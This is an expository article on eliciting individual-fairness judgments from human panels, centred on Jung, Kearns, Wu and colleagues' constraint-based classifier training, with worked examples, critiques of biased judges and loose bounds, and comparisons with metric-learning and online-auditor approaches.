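# Eliciting and enforcing individual fairness from human judges: the work of Zhiwei Steven Wu and colleagues

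## Why ask people what is fair

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how to stop automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or who stays in jail before trial, from treating some people unfairly. Most work in the field starts from a definition of fairness that researchers write as a formula. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, start from people's answers instead. They show a person pairs of individuals, ask how the two in each pair should fare relative to each other, and train the most accurate decision rule that respects the answers up to a set tolerance.

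The paper is joint work by Christopher Jung, Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth, Logan Stapleton and Zhiwei Steven Wu, listed alphabetically. Wu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who completed his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, supervised by Kearns and Roth. For a talk in Caltech's *Special Seminar in CMS and HSS* in February 2020, he described his research as a response to the tension between machine learning and society. One of his two guiding questions was how to align machine learning with societal values, "especially privacy and fairness".

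### Groups and individuals

A classifier is a rule that gives each individual a yes-or-no label, such as "will reoffend" or "gets the loan". Usually, a learning algorithm picks the rule that mislabels the fewest past cases. A randomised classifier picks among such rules at random, with fixed probabilities, so each individual has some chance, say 70%, of getting the positive label.

Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across groups. One common choice is the false positive rate. For a classifier that predicts reoffending, this is the share of people who did not reoffend that the classifier had labelled as future reoffenders. Suppose that 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods do not reoffend, and that the classifier had flagged 40 of them in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. The false positive rates are 40% and 20%, and group fairness would require the designer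 to make them equal, for instance at 30% each.

But the target doesn't specify which 30. The designer could reach it in part by flagging ten more people in the second neighbourhood, more or less at random, and none of the ten could learn from the statistic why a near-identical neighbour escaped. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this complaint about a related group measure, statistical parity, which requires the people who receive a given decision to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. In one of their examples, a firm satisfies an audit by interviewing enough minority candidates, but takes little care to invite the strongest. The firm meets the parity requirement, and could later use the weaker candidates as an excuse to discriminate. In another, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but picks people likely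 to want the product from one group and people very unlikely to want it from the other.

What Dwork and colleagues put in its place is individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. To make this exact they assume a similarity metric d, a function that assigns to any two individuals x and y a number for how far apart they are with respect to the task at hand. Two people may be close for the purposes of a loan and far apart for the purposes of a heart operation. A randomised classifier M sends each individual to a probability distribution over outcomes, and the classifier is fair if

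D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D measures the distance between the two distributions. With only two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, the left-hand side is just the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. So if Alice and Bob apply for a loan, the metric puts them 0.1 apart, and Alice has a 70% chance of approval, Bob's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. If the metric puts them 1 apart, the condition places no limit on Bob's chance at all.

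A classifier can always meet the condition by giving everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore search the classifiers that meet it for the one with the lowest expected loss to the organisation making the decisions. They show that this search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The same metric can lead to different outcomes. Given a metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser may target people with good credit and another may target people with poor credit, provided that each treats similar customers alike.

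### The missing metric

Nearly all the moral judgment in this scheme lies in the choice of d, as an example from Dwork and colleagues shows. A minority, S, makes up a tenth of the population. The metric sorts everyone into two clusters by something close to credit score, and nine tenths of S land in the lower cluster. The fairness condition requires similar treatment within each cluster but not between them, so it allows an advertiser hostile to S to show the lower cluster a message designed to repel customers. The advertiser loses most of S and keeps most of its other business. The definition rules this out only if someone has already decided that members of S are closer to the rest of the population than their credit scores suggest.

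Dwork and colleagues called the availability of the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expected that in practice it would be society's best current approximation. It would be public and open to revision, and a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Credit scores and test scores already serve as metrics of a kind, they noted, though a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. They thought machine learning could help build the metric for pairs of people within the same group, but that human insight might be necessary for pairs from different groups, which are the ones at issue in most complaints of discrimination. They also sketched an expert panel that would state the distance between any two people, and asked how few such questions would be enough to approximate the whole metric.

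Seven years later the metric was still an assumption. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) added a small slack to the definition. They observed that no method that only samples distances can guarantee this version for every pair, so they looked for a weaker guarantee. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) wrote that individual fairness's need for a metric had "prevented its use in practice", and proposed to approximate one by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions. Jung, Kearns and Roth had worked on the problem with Stephen Gillen in 2018. As Jung and colleagues recount, the algorithm in that work was told only which pairs had suffered a violation, but the four still assumed that the violations followed exactly from a metric of a simple linear form.

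The later paper drops the metric. It treats questions that call for a number as hard for people to answer, and few could say whether two defendants are 0.2 or 0.3 apart. Its method collects comparisons instead and trains the classifier on them directly, without reconstructing any distances. The answers also don't have to be consistent in the way distances are. If A is close to B and B is close to C, a metric limits how far A can be from C, but a judge (anyone whose fairness judgments the method collects) may consider A similar to B and B similar to C and have no view about A and C.

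### The argument for collecting judgments

So far, asking people is a technical fix for the lack of a workable metric. By 2021 Wu and colleagues had a broader argument, which would apply even if such a metric existed. It starts from the observation that when researchers propose definitions of fairness and impose them, they can only produce notions with a simple analytic description. This is close to a truism. It does not prove that fairness in lending or sentencing lacks such a description, only that if it does, the usual procedure will never capture fairness in those areas.

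Even a good formula for fairness reflects the choice of whoever wrote it, and Jung and colleagues doubt that researchers alone are best placed to choose. They cite work on the power imbalances and biases that arise when only designers and researchers take part in the discussion, and a study in which many practitioners had little contact with the institutions that use their algorithms. They also appeal to philosophers who hold that the people a decision affects, and experts who know its context, judge best whether it is fair. They conclude that judges must be free to express their own view of fairness, rather than vote among existing definitions such as statistical parity, and must be able to take part without understanding how a learning algorithm works.

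Jung and colleagues also claim that people often cannot spell out their conception of fairness but can recognise particular cases of fairness and unfairness. They compare this to moral perception, a theory on which people know moral facts by perceiving them rather than by applying rules. As an example, they cite a tweet by the tennis player James Blake, written after an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final. Blake said that he had said worse without a penalty, that umpires had sometimes given him a "soft warning" first, and that Williams deserved at least that courtesy. He did not need a general theory of penalties to make this complaint. Jung and colleagues find two judgments in it: Williams should have fared no worse than Blake would have in a similar situation, and the umpire was unfair because she did fare worse.

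The example may suit the argument too well, because Blake knew the sport and was comparing conduct he understood. A judge who sees two strangers as two rows of data has far less to go on. The authors also do not test whether the same judge would give the same answers a week later. People can plausibly recognise unfairness when they meet it, but the tweet does not support the further claim that they can do so reliably from a handful of recorded attributes.

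The last step is an analogy with machine learning. Nobody has managed to write down a simple rule that tells a cat from a dog in a photograph, but algorithms can learn to do it from labelled examples. Jung and colleagues take this to be the premise on which all of machine learning's success rests, and they propose to treat fairness the same way, deriving the constraints from people's judgments of cases. The analogy is good up to a point. We can check a prediction of reoffending by waiting to see what happens, but no later event shows whether two defendants should have been treated equally.

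### Fairness and justice

Judges are asked only to compare people. A judge may say that defendant A should fare at least as well as defendant B, but is never asked whether A should go free. Jung and colleagues defend this restriction by distinguishing fairness, which they take to concern the equality of outcomes, from justice, which they take to concern their correctness. They illustrate the distinction with a remark the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly made after the campus protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. He said the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else.

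The learning algorithm handles correctness by minimizing errors against the recorded outcomes. This keeps the judge's task small, but it also means that a classifier that labels every defendant a future reoffender satisfies any set of comparisons. Only its disagreement with the records counts against it. Suppose the records count any new arrest as reoffending, and police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood than in another. A judge who knows this can insist that a man from the first neighbourhood do no worse than a man from the second, but has no way to say that the first man's record is wrong.

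### When the judges are biased

The form of the comparisons changed between versions of the paper. Jung and five colleagues posted it in May 2019 as *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness*. In the abstract, they set out to revisit Dwork and colleagues' definition and remove its need for a fully specified metric. Judges in that version could only mark pairs of people who should receive approximately equal treatment. In October 2020 they gave the paper its present title and added ordered pairs, so that a judge could also require that applicant Alice be at least as likely to get a loan as applicant Bob, without requiring the reverse. They published it in 2021 at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), with a discussion of limitations.

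In that discussion they consider the objection that biased judges will produce a biased classifier. They reply that the method is meant to put into practice what the judges think is fair. If the judges report their views truthfully, the result should be a model that those same judges believe is unbiased. Because they treat both bias and fairness as subjective, they see no further fact in this setting for the model to get wrong. They admit that this may make colleagues in algorithmic fairness uncomfortable, but point out that the position is well established in ethics and normative economics. In their view, a designer who wants an objective standard of neutrality should seek it in the choice of whom to ask and how to ask them.

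The reply is consistent, but it concerns whether the judges are satisfied, while the objection concerns the people they are biased against. A panel of ten loan officers might all sincerely believe that applicants from a certain district are bad risks, and so never mark one of them as the equal of anyone from elsewhere. No constraint then protects those applicants from worse treatment than outsiders. The classifier meets all the panel's demands and each officer believes it is unbiased, but nobody has consulted the people from the district. The ordered pairs of 2020 make this somewhat worse. With only equal-treatment pairs, prejudiced judges could withhold protection, or require that a strong applicant from the district be treated the same as a weak one from outside. With ordered pairs, they can also require that outsiders do at least as well as people from the district.

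Putting someone from the district on the panel would help, but the method weights each constraint by the share of judges who endorse it, so a lone dissenter among ten counts for only a tenth. Jung and colleagues began by asking who gets to define what is fair, and their proposal gives much of that power to whoever selects the judges, a problem they leave to future work. Finding suitable judges is also difficult in practice. For criminal risk scores, they name inmates as relevant people to ask, but inmates were hard to reach, and the judges in their own study were undergraduates whom the scores did not affect.

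A designer who distrusts the panel has a partial safeguard, because the algorithm can enforce a conventional group-fairness rule, such as equal false positive rates across districts, together with the judges' constraints. Jung and colleagues describe this combination as a way for elicited judgments to correct the statistical rules, rather than the reverse. A designer who used it against a biased panel would again be relying on a formula that researchers had chosen.

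## Turning pairwise judgments into constraints

A judge who sees two individuals, A and B, picks one of four answers: the two must get the same outcome, A must do at least as well as B, B must do at least as well as A, or their outcomes may differ without restriction. Jung and colleagues record each answer as a set of ordered pairs. The pair (x, x′) means that x′ must do at least as well as x, so the constraint always protects the second person.

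| Judge's answer | Ordered pairs recorded |
|---|---|
| A and B must get the same outcome | (A, B) and (B, A) |
| A must do at least as well as B | (B, A) |
| B must do at least as well as A | (A, B) |
| No constraint | none |

A requirement that two people get the same outcome needs no separate notation, because it means that each must do at least as well as the other.

Here, a person does well if they have a high chance of getting the positive label, which is assumed to be the one people want. A designer predicting reoffending must therefore make "will not reoffend" the positive label or reverse every pair.

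The judges say whether two people should get the same outcome, but the constraints apply only to each person's chance of getting it. Jung and colleagues call this "a bit of a relaxation", and it can be a large one. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to choose between a rule that approves Alice and refuses Bob and a rule that does the opposite. Each applicant has a 50% chance of approval, so the lender meets a demand for the same treatment, but every toss gives the loan to only one of them. A judge who picked the first answer, which requires that both get the favourable outcome or both the unfavourable one, would have reason to complain.

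### Weights and tolerances

With several judges, each ordered pair has a weight w, the share of judges whose answers include that pair. If six judges out of ten say that Alice must do at least as well as Bob, one says that the two must get the same outcome, and three impose no constraint, then (Bob, Alice) has weight 0.7 and (Alice, Bob) has weight 0.1. One sentence in the paper describes w with the two people swapped, but the formula beside it uses the same order as this report.

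Jung and colleagues consider it intractable to enforce every constraint exactly, so they add two tolerances. The pair tolerance, γ, is the amount by which the protected person's chance may fall short before the shortfall counts as a violation. Anything beyond γ is excess, written α. The violation budget, η, limits the average excess over all the ordered pairs put to the judges, after multiplying each excess by the weight of its constraint. The learning problem is then to choose a randomised classifier D, and an excess αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every ordered pair of people in the training data, so as to

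minimise err(D)

subject to pᵢ − pⱼ ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every ordered pair (xᵢ, xⱼ),

and (1/m) Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ ≤ η.

Here err(D) is the expected share of training labels that D gets wrong, pᵢ is person i's chance of the positive label, and m is the number of ordered pairs presented to the judges. A pair that no judge constrained has weight zero, so its excess can be as large as necessary without penalty. Because the α's are part of the solution, optimizing for accuracy also determines which constraints the classifier will break and by how much.

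When η is zero, a judge who asks for two people to get the same outcome in effect sets their distance in Dwork and colleagues' similarity metric to γ, and a judge who imposes no constraint sets it to 1, which allows any difference in their outcomes. Judges can't say that two people are somewhat similar, because every constrained pair gets the same γ, which the designer picks.

### The tennis example

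Jung and colleagues illustrate the budget with their tennis case. Half the judges think that Serena Williams should be treated at least as well as James Blake, 70% think that she should be treated at least as well as John McEnroe, and nobody imposes anything else. Three players make six ordered pairs. The good label is "no penalty", and the umpire gives it to Williams 50% of the time, to Blake 80% and to McEnroe 90%. If γ is 0, the whole of each gap counts:

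(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.43 / 6 ≈ 0.072.

This breaks a budget of 0.07. If the designer now sets γ to 0.1, each gap shrinks by that amount before it counts:

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.31 / 6 ≈ 0.052.

The same umpire, behaving in the same way, now passes.

A budget of η = 0.07 is looser than it sounds. With γ back at 0, raising Williams's rate from 50% to 51% brings the average just below 0.07, although she still trails McEnroe by 39 percentage points. The average is low because the formula divides by all six ordered pairs, including the four on which no judge had a demand. Adding a fourth player about whom the judges demand nothing would raise the number of pairs to twelve. The original umpire's average would then fall to 0.036, which is within the budget. A value of η therefore means little unless one also knows how many of the pairs the judges saw drew no demand.

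### When judges disagree

The definitions allow conflicting answers to be satisfied together. Suppose one judge requires that Williams do at least as well as Blake and another requires the reverse. If both tolerances are zero, only equal chances satisfy both judges, which is possible because "at least as well" allows a tie. No answer on the list lets a judge demand that one person do strictly better than another, or that two people be treated differently. Treating everyone alike therefore satisfies any set of answers. Jung and colleagues assume that a classifier that does this is always available, so conflict among judges can make the result less accurate but can't make the problem unsolvable.

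Even when judges' answers are inconsistent, the chances the classifier assigns are numbers, so limits on some pairs also limit others. If one judge wants A and B to get the same outcome and another wants the same for B and C, then at zero tolerance A and C must have equal chances, even if both judges would have called those two very different. With γ at 0.1 and no violation budget, A and C can be at most 0.2 apart. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives the general rule for demands of similar treatment. If people are points and each protected pair is joined by a link as long as its permitted gap, the largest gap allowed between any two people is the length of the shortest route between them. Chances can't differ by more than 1, so a route of length 1 or more imposes nothing. At γ = 0.05, a chain of twenty links therefore doesn't constrain the two people at its ends. At γ = 0, a chain of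 any length requires equal chances, so if a panel's answers link everybody together, the classifier must treat everybody alike.

The budget η determines how much influence a minority of judges has on the classifier. At η = 0, the excess must be zero on every constraint with even one supporter, so a constraint supported by one judge in a thousand is as binding as one supported by the other 999. At any η above zero, breaking a constraint uses budget in proportion to its weight. Exceeding the tolerance by 0.1 on a constraint that nine judges in ten support uses as much budget as exceeding it by 0.9 on a constraint that one in ten supports. Breaking constraints with few supporters therefore uses the least budget, and the best solution will break them wherever doing so improves accuracy enough.

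Weights of this kind count supporters and do not reflect how strongly a judge feels or how much the judge knows. They are comparable only if all the judges see the same pairs, because a pair seen by only one judge can have at most one supporter.

A designer could instead let the panel vote on each pair. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, studies panels of auditors who review past decisions and point out pairs treated unfairly. He allows any voting rule under which an extra objection never removes a violation. Majority rule qualifies, and so does a rule that counts a violation whenever at least one auditor objects. Bechavod proves that such a panel can be analysed as a single auditor, who may differ from pair to pair. For example, suppose three loan officers would accept gaps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 between two applicants. Under majority rule the panel objects as soon as the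 gap passes 0.1, just as the middle officer would alone. On another pair, a different officer may be in the middle. Majority rule gives a lone dissenter no influence, which is harsher than the weights of Jung and colleagues, but it also prevents one eccentric judge from binding everybody, as one can when η = 0.

### Asking people for the tolerance

Jung and colleagues ask people which pairs to protect, but not how large a gap would be acceptable. Shah asks people both questions separately. The study uses the COMPAS data, records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating the COMPAS risk-scoring tool. Thirty Black respondents each judged 200 pairs of Black defendants, and thirty White respondents each judged 200 pairs of White defendants, which gave 12,000 answers. For each pair, respondents saw two profiles without race, a risk score for each,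 and the difference between the scores. Shah told them that the defendants counted as similarly situated and asked whether the difference was acceptable.

For each respondent, Shah estimated the gap at which acceptance would fall to 50%. The median was 0.039 among the Black respondents and 0.063 among the White respondents. On another summary of the same answers, the uncertainty interval for the difference between the panels includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the two populations differ. Both medians are well below the 0.1 of the tennis example. Respondents had just heard that the two defendants were similar, which may have made them stricter, so these figures are at best a rough guide to γ. Still, they suggest that a designer who picks a round number may pick one that many people would reject. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *I think this is fair*,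 where 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit-rating model, mostly with group measures. The participants' limits varied but were stricter than the ones experts usually apply.

A model can also meet a tolerance on scores without changing any decision, which helps nobody. Shah took a model that exceeded the two medians on 22% of the pairs that were similar under a fitted metric, and moved every score 90% of the way to 0.5. This removed all the violations, but every score stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, so no yes-or-no decision changed and accuracy stayed at 68.1%. The method is less attractive under the definitions of Jung and colleagues, where the score is the person's actual chance of the good outcome. Cutting a 90% chance of a loan to 54% means refusing that applicant 46% of the time instead of 10%, and the extra refusals count as errors if the applicant would have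 repaid.

### Learning a metric instead

Other researchers also question people about fairness, but use the answers to reconstruct a similarity metric. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it". In each round, a lender assigns each applicant in a new batch a probability of receiving a loan. The regulator then points out every pair of applicants whose probabilities differ by more than the true distance between them allows. Gillen and colleagues assume that this distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two people's recorded attributes after a fixed linear transformation. The transformation might, for example, give repayment history more weight and age almost none.

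Since the form of the distance is known, complaints about past applicants are informative about future ones. Gillen and colleagues prove that the number of violations above a tiny size grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the bound. Their result requires the regulator to catch every violation and to judge exactly as some Mahalanobis distance would. Wu later helped remove both requirements. According to Bechavod, *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) requires only one reported violation in each round that has any, and makes no assumption about the form of the similarity judgments. In all this work the feedback arrives after the decisions, whereas the judges of Jung and colleagues answer before anyone has trained a classifier.

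In Ilvento's proposal, a human arbiter mainly answers questions of the form "is a closer to b or to c?". Her method picks a reference person and uses these comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from that person. It then asks the arbiter for numerical distances at a few chosen points in the sorted list and estimates the rest from those. If Alice is 0.2 from the reference person and Bob is 0.5 away, the two must be at least 0.3 apart, so a classifier may let their chances of a positive outcome differ by up to 0.3. Errors in this method always make the constraint stricter than necessary. For example, two people equally far from the reference person are treated as identical, even if they are very different. To reduce this problem, the method can be repeated with other reference people, keeping the largest distance found for each pair.

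Sorting a thousand people takes on the order of ten thousand comparisons per reference person, but only a few dozen numerical distances. The main results also require a single arbiter, or several who agree on everything, whose answers never change or contradict one another. Ilvento gives a second version in which the arbiter may call a comparison too close to judge and may report distances with limited error.

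Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes. Their experts answer only "is i more similar to j or k?", and the chance of a wrong answer depends on how close the comparison is. If the squared distance from i is 1 to j and 2 to k, the expert correctly picks j about 73% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to pick either. Like Gillen and colleagues, they assume a Mahalanobis distance, and theirs depends on only a few combinations of attributes. They prove that their algorithm recovers this distance with an error that shrinks as the number of people grows.

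In their tests, classifiers trained with the recovered metric were almost exactly as fair when measured by the true one. But the true metric was a random matrix, and a computer generated the answers from it. With 120 people and half of all possible questions, the method needs about 840,000 answers, far more than any panel of experts would give. Olson and colleagues add that the algorithm could help tune AI models in robotics and computer vision, where human feedback sometimes consists of such relative comparisons.

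A learned metric covers every pair, including people who arrive after the questioning has ended, while direct constraints cover only the pairs that judges compared. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, and forty judges who each answer 50 different questions will cover 0.4% of them. Jung and colleagues can prove something about the average violation among new pairs, but the judges' answers impose no constraint on two particular people whom nobody compared. The metric's wider coverage depends on the assumption that one coherent distance underlies all the answers. If the judges contradict themselves or each other, a metric learner has to treat some of their answers as noise, whereas Jung and colleagues can keep every answer unchanged.

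In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) suggest viewing the methods of both Gillen and Jung as metric learning combined with enforcement. This description suits the algorithm of Gillen and colleagues, which narrows down an unknown distance metric as complaints come in, but not so much the method of Jung and colleagues, because their constraints don't give a distance for pairs outside the questionnaire.

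Shah's study gives some idea of how much a metric can leave out. Before the tolerance questions, ten annotators judged whether the defendants in each pair were similarly situated, for 500 pairs from each of the two populations. Their agreement was 0.55 for one population and 0.51 for the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis metric to the majority answer on each pair, so the fit did not reflect how many annotators had dissented. Shah then used this metric to select the pairs for the tolerance study. The instructions told respondents that an earlier phase had "already confirmed" the similarity of each pair, but for any pair the annotators had not seen, that confirmation came from the metric.

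## Training a classifier under the constraints

Standard learning software minimises errors one person at a time and has no place for a limit on the gap between two people. Jung and colleagues therefore turn the judges' limits into costs that such software can handle. They start by adding a penalty to the error for every limit that the classifier breaks:

err(D) + Σ λᵢⱼ (pᵢ − pⱼ − αᵢⱼ − γ) + τ ((1/m) Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ − η).

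Here λᵢⱼ is the penalty rate on the constraint that j must do at least as well as i, τ is the penalty rate on the violation budget, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Both rates must be nonnegative. If they are too low, the classifier that minimizes the objective violates the judges' constraints. If they are too high, it loses more accuracy than the constraints require. The right rates depend on the data, so the algorithm has to search for them.

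### A game between penalties and classifiers

The search is a repeated game between two imaginary players. In each round, one player sets the penalty rates to make the total above as large as possible. The other player then picks a classifier, and an excess for each pair, to make the total as small as possible.

Picking the classifier is an ordinary learning problem, because a penalty on a gap splits into a separate cost for each of the two people. Raising pᵢ widens the gap and raising pⱼ narrows it. Labelling person i positive therefore costs

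(1/n if i's true label is 0, otherwise nothing) + Σⱼ (λᵢⱼ − λⱼᵢ),

and labelling i negative costs 1/n if i's true label is 1, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose there are 100 people, so each error costs 0.01. Person i has true label 1, person j has true label 0, and a judge requires j to do at least as well as i. The most accurate classifier labels i positive and j negative, which breaks the constraint. A penalty of λᵢⱼ = 0.03 changes the costs as follows.

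| Person | Positive, without penalty | Positive, with penalty | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| i (true label 1) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| j (true label 0) | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |

The labels that minimise error plus penalty are now negative for i and positive for j, so both labels flip. Both people are now labelled wrongly and j is ahead of i, so this is no compromise either. While j is ahead, the penalty falls, and when it drops below 0.01 both labels flip back. The algorithm finally outputs a randomised classifier, which picks a round at random and uses that round's classifier. If i was ahead in half of the rounds and j in the other half, each has a 50% chance of the positive label. The constraint then holds exactly, but the expected number of errors across the two people is one.

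The algorithm gives a pair the maximum excess of 1 if its penalty λᵢⱼ is at least τwᵢⱼ/m, and no excess otherwise. This threshold accounts for how much of the violation budget the pair's excess would use. With τ = 1 and 50 pairs, it is 0.02 for a constraint that every judge supports and 0.002 for one that a tenth of them support. Because weakly supported constraints have lower thresholds, the algorithm breaks them first.

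The player who sets the penalties moves first, without seeing the reply. Jung and colleagues have this player follow learning rules with low regret, meaning that, averaged over many rounds, the penalties do almost as well as the best fixed penalties chosen in hindsight. The λ's are updated by exponentiated gradient descent, which keeps a running score for each pair, raising it when the gap exceeds what γ and the excess allow and lowering it when the gap is smaller. The rule then divides a total penalty of at most C_λ among the pairs, with each pair's share growing exponentially in its score. A pair whose limit the classifier keeps breaking soon receives most of the penalty. Plain gradient descent is enough for τ, which rises when the excesses exceed the budget, falls when they are below it, and stays between 0 and a cap C_τ.

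Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed that if one player in such a game always gives the best reply and the other has low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing strategy alone. The argument requires the total to be linear in each player's choices. Randomisation makes it linear, because a person's chance of the positive label is an average over the classifiers in the mixture.

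### What the convergence theorem promises

Jung and colleagues prove that the game needs

T = ((2C_λ√(log n) + C_τ) / ν)²

rounds, each with one call to the learning oracle, a subroutine that they assume can find the cheapest classifier for any set of costs. The error of the resulting classifier on the training data is at most 2ν above that of the best classifier that meets all the constraints. Its own constraints hold only approximately. Each gap may exceed its limit by (1 + 2ν)/C_λ, and the violation budget may overrun by (1 + 2ν)/C_τ.

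The slack comes from the caps on the penalties. Error always lies between 0 and 1, so near equilibrium the classifier's total penalty can't exceed 1 + 2ν, or some fair classifier would be a better reply. If one gap exceeded its limit by s, the other player could put all of C_λ on that pair, making the penalty C_λ × s. So s can be at most (1 + 2ν)/C_λ. Higher caps reduce the slack but require more rounds.

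For the 5,829 defendants in the COMPAS data that Jung and colleagues used, setting both caps to 10 and ν to 0.05 requires about 1.9 million oracle calls. The theorem guarantees an error within 10 percentage points of the best and a slack of 0.11 on every limit. This guarantee is weak because the slack exceeds the whole violation budget in the tennis example, which was 0.07. Reducing the slack to 0.01 and the error margin to 2 points would take about 5 billion calls. These are worst-case figures, but in the human study a typical run settled within 1,000 rounds.

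Jung and colleagues call the algorithm oracle-efficient, meaning that it runs in polynomial time if each oracle call counts as a single step. They use this standard because finding the most accurate classifier is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers and without fairness constraints. The theorem shows that the constraints add little to this difficulty, because a method for solving the ordinary learning problem can be used many times to solve the constrained one.

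In practice there is no perfect oracle, so Jung and colleagues substitute a fast heuristic for linear classifiers. They acknowledge that this rules out worst-case guarantees. A remark in the full version of their paper adds that if the heuristic's replies fall short of the best ones by some average amount, the approximation error of the whole game grows by that same amount. This shortfall usually can't be measured without knowing the best reply. A designer can still check the finished classifier's fairness on the training data by computing each person's chance and comparing the gaps with the limits, but can't check whether a more accurate classifier would have met the same limits.

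### From judged pairs to new ones

A lender cares less about past applicants than about the next ones, whom no judge has compared. To address this, Jung and colleagues define the fairness loss of a pair (x, x′) as its excess multiplied by its weight:

w × max(0, p(x) − p(x′) − γ).

For a new pair, w is the share who would support the constraint if someone asked them. The generalisation theorem states that a classifier's average loss on the judged pairs is close to its expected loss on a random new pair, given enough data. More exactly, draw n people independently from a population and then m pairs at random from among them. The probability that the two losses differ by more than 2ε, for any randomised classifier at all, is at most

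8 (2en/d)^(dk) exp(−nε²/32) + (2en/d)^(dk′) exp(−8mε²),

where k = ln(2n²)/(8ε²) + 1 and k′ = 2 ln(2m)/ε² + 1. The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of people whom those classifiers can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with nine numerical attributes, d is 10.

The proof is harder than the usual one for error rates, partly because pairs share people and so are not independent. Among a thousand applicants, one unusual person affects 999 pairs. The proof handles this by bounding how much the average over all pairs can move when one person changes.

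The other difficulty is that a mixture's loss is not the average of its classifiers' losses. Suppose Bob must do at least as well as Alice. A classifier that approves only Alice has the maximum loss on this pair and one that approves only Bob has none, so their average loss is half the maximum. But choosing between them by coin toss gives both people the same chance of approval, so the mixture has no loss. It is therefore not enough to prove that each classifier behaves similarly on old and new pairs. Jung and colleagues show that an equal mixture of a limited number of classifiers can closely approximate any mixture, and then count the ways such small mixtures can label the data.

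The theorem's guarantee holds only on average over pairs, so it does not protect any particular pair. For example, an average loss of 0.01 could mean that one pair in a hundred suffers the largest possible violation of a constraint that every judge supports.

The paper does not evaluate the bound at a realistic sample size. With n = 5,829, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first term alone has nearly 8,000 digits. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative here. The first term falls below 1 only at around 300 million people. The lemma behind the theorem gives a value of k about 64 times larger than the printed one, which raises that figure to around 30 billion. Bounds of this type are often very loose, so the classifier may generalise much better than this, but the theorem does not guarantee good generalisation on a data set like COMPAS. It does show that enough data would eventually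 suffice, whatever the judges' opinions are.

### Adding a group-fairness rule

The combination with group fairness appears in the paper's abstract, but the main text neither works it out nor reports an experiment on it. It is still plausible, because the game can handle any constraint that is linear in people's chances of getting the positive label. A group's false positive rate is linear in those chances because it is their average among the members whose true label is 0.

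A designer could therefore limit the difference between two groups' false positive rates and give that limit its own penalty. Suppose the first group has 50 people with true label 0, the second has 20, and the first group's rate is too high. A penalty of 0.3 adds 0.3/50 = 0.006 to the cost of a positive label for each of the 50, and subtracts 0.3/20 = 0.015 from that cost for each of the 20. The oracle still receives a list of costs. A solution always exists, because a classifier that treats everyone alike also equalises the false positive rates.

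Some group statistics are harder to use as constraints. One is the share of people labelled positive by the classifier whose true label is positive, because the denominator changes with the classifier. The paper doesn't answer the empirical question of whether a combined rule would be much less accurate.

### Learning from an auditor's complaints

The algorithm of Jung and colleagues needs a fixed set of people and judgments collected in advance. Yahav Bechavod, Jung and Wu drop both requirements in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*. In each of T rounds, k people arrive and an auditor responds to the chances the learner assigns them. The work of Gillen and colleagues also has people arriving in batches and an auditor, but this auditor names at most one unfairly treated pair per round. The learner also finds out everyone's true label before the next round.

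The auditor has a distance in mind for each pair of people and objects when the gap in their treatment exceeds that distance by more than a fixed sensitivity. The distances must be non-negative and symmetric, but may change from round to round. People can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. Symmetry rules out one kind of judgment that the offline method allows, because the auditor can object that two people are treated too differently but can't require only that Bob do at least as well as Alice.

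Bechavod, Jung and Wu reduce the problem to ordinary online classification by adding artificial examples to the data. If the auditor objects that Alice's chance is too far above Bob's, the algorithm adds C copies of Alice with a negative label and C copies of Bob with a positive label to that round's batch. Training an ordinary learning algorithm on these copies pushes Alice's chance down and Bob's up, as the penalty λ does in the offline game.

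The number of copies must be large enough for a complaint to outweigh any gain in accuracy. The learner is compared with the best single policy that would have satisfied a slightly stricter auditor in every round, where ε is the difference in strictness. In a round of k people that draws a complaint, the learner can make at most k fewer errors than that policy, but the copies add at least Cε more to its loss, where C is the number of copies of each person. Setting C to (k + 1)/ε therefore makes the learner's total loss for that round at least 1 higher than the policy's. With ten people per round and ε = 0.1, this means 110 copies of each person, so the algorithm trains on 220 invented people for every ten real ones.

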